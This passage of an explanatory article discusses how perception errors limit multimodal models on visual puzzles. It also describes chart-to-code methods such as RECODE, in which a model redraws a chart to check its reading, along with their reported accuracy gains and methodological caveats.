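The team also inspected the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of failures to perception. Perfect perception might prevent fewer failures than that, because the team assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so a misreading could hide a later mistake in reasoning. Their counts for 200 puzzles suggest that this happened often. With descriptions, perception errors fell from 103 to 62, but reasoning errors rose from 17 to 34, so only 24 more puzzles were solved.

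Wang and colleagues attribute the entire improvement to better perception, because the descriptions contain nothing about the rule. But the prompts also included instructions to look for features that people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes, which is a useful hint about what the rules involve. Both models are old, and newer ones may need less help.

Descriptions suit these puzzles because a phrase such as "a green L-shape in the top left corner" includes almost everything the rule depends on. A written description of a maze or a contour plot leaves out much more. A chart description written before the question is asked may cover the title and the general trend but omit the one bar that the question is about. The models in this study still had the pictures, so they had access to any details missing from the descriptions. False descriptions could still have caused errors, as they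 did in the medical experiments.

### Redrawing the chart to check it

A model that misreads a bar as 55 can reread its own text many times without finding the error. If it writes a program that redraws the chart from its reading, the bar will be visibly taller than in the original image.

Several methods have a model correct the code it writes to reproduce a chart. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to revise its code after seeing the chart it drew. *Improved Iterative Refinement for Chart-to-Code Generation via Structured Instruction* (2025) has the model describe the differences between the original chart and its own version, and keeps a revision only if it scores closer to the original on a set of image-similarity measures. In *Simple Test-Time Refinement for Plot-to-Code Generation via Visual-Code Diagnostics* (2026), a separate checker identifies the type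 of error and the suspect lines of code, and the model rewrites only those lines, which protects the parts that were already right.

*RECODE* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much redrawing a chart improves answers to questions about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes five programs to redraw the chart, and the system keeps the one whose drawing differs least from the original, pixel by pixel. Gemini then compares the two images, lists the differences and writes five revised programs, and the process repeats. Finally, Gemini answers the question using the original image and the best program. On CharXiv's 1,000 reasoning questions, accuracy was 58% with direct prompting, 73% with the best of the first five programs, 76% after one round of correction and 77% after two. On ChartQA, accuracy rose from 89.4% to 93.2%.

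Most of the improvement came before any correction. A smaller test with 200 questions separates the steps:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image only | 75% |
| One program | 78% |
| Program written panel by panel and part by part | 82% |
| Random data forbidden | 85% |
| Printed text extracted first | 89% |
| Best of five programs, chosen by comparing pixels | 92% |
| One round of correction | 94% |
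| Two rounds of correction | 95% |

Comparing the drawings with the original, both to choose a program and to correct it, accounted for 6 of the 20 points, or 12 questions. The other 14 points came from writing the chart out more carefully. For example, Gemini often wrote code that generated random points with a similar overall shape until it was prompted to write down the values it saw. The small test also favours the method, because an AI model had already redrawn its charts in code.

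Shen and colleagues didn't give direct prompting as much computation as their own system, which writes up to 15 programs before it answers. Taking the most common of 15 direct answers might also have beaten 58%. They also measured how many answers were correct, not how accurately the redrawn charts reproduced colours and values. The pixel comparison is a crude guide to that accuracy, because drawing a bar at 52 instead of 50 changes only a thin strip of pixels, and a different font in the title could easily change more.
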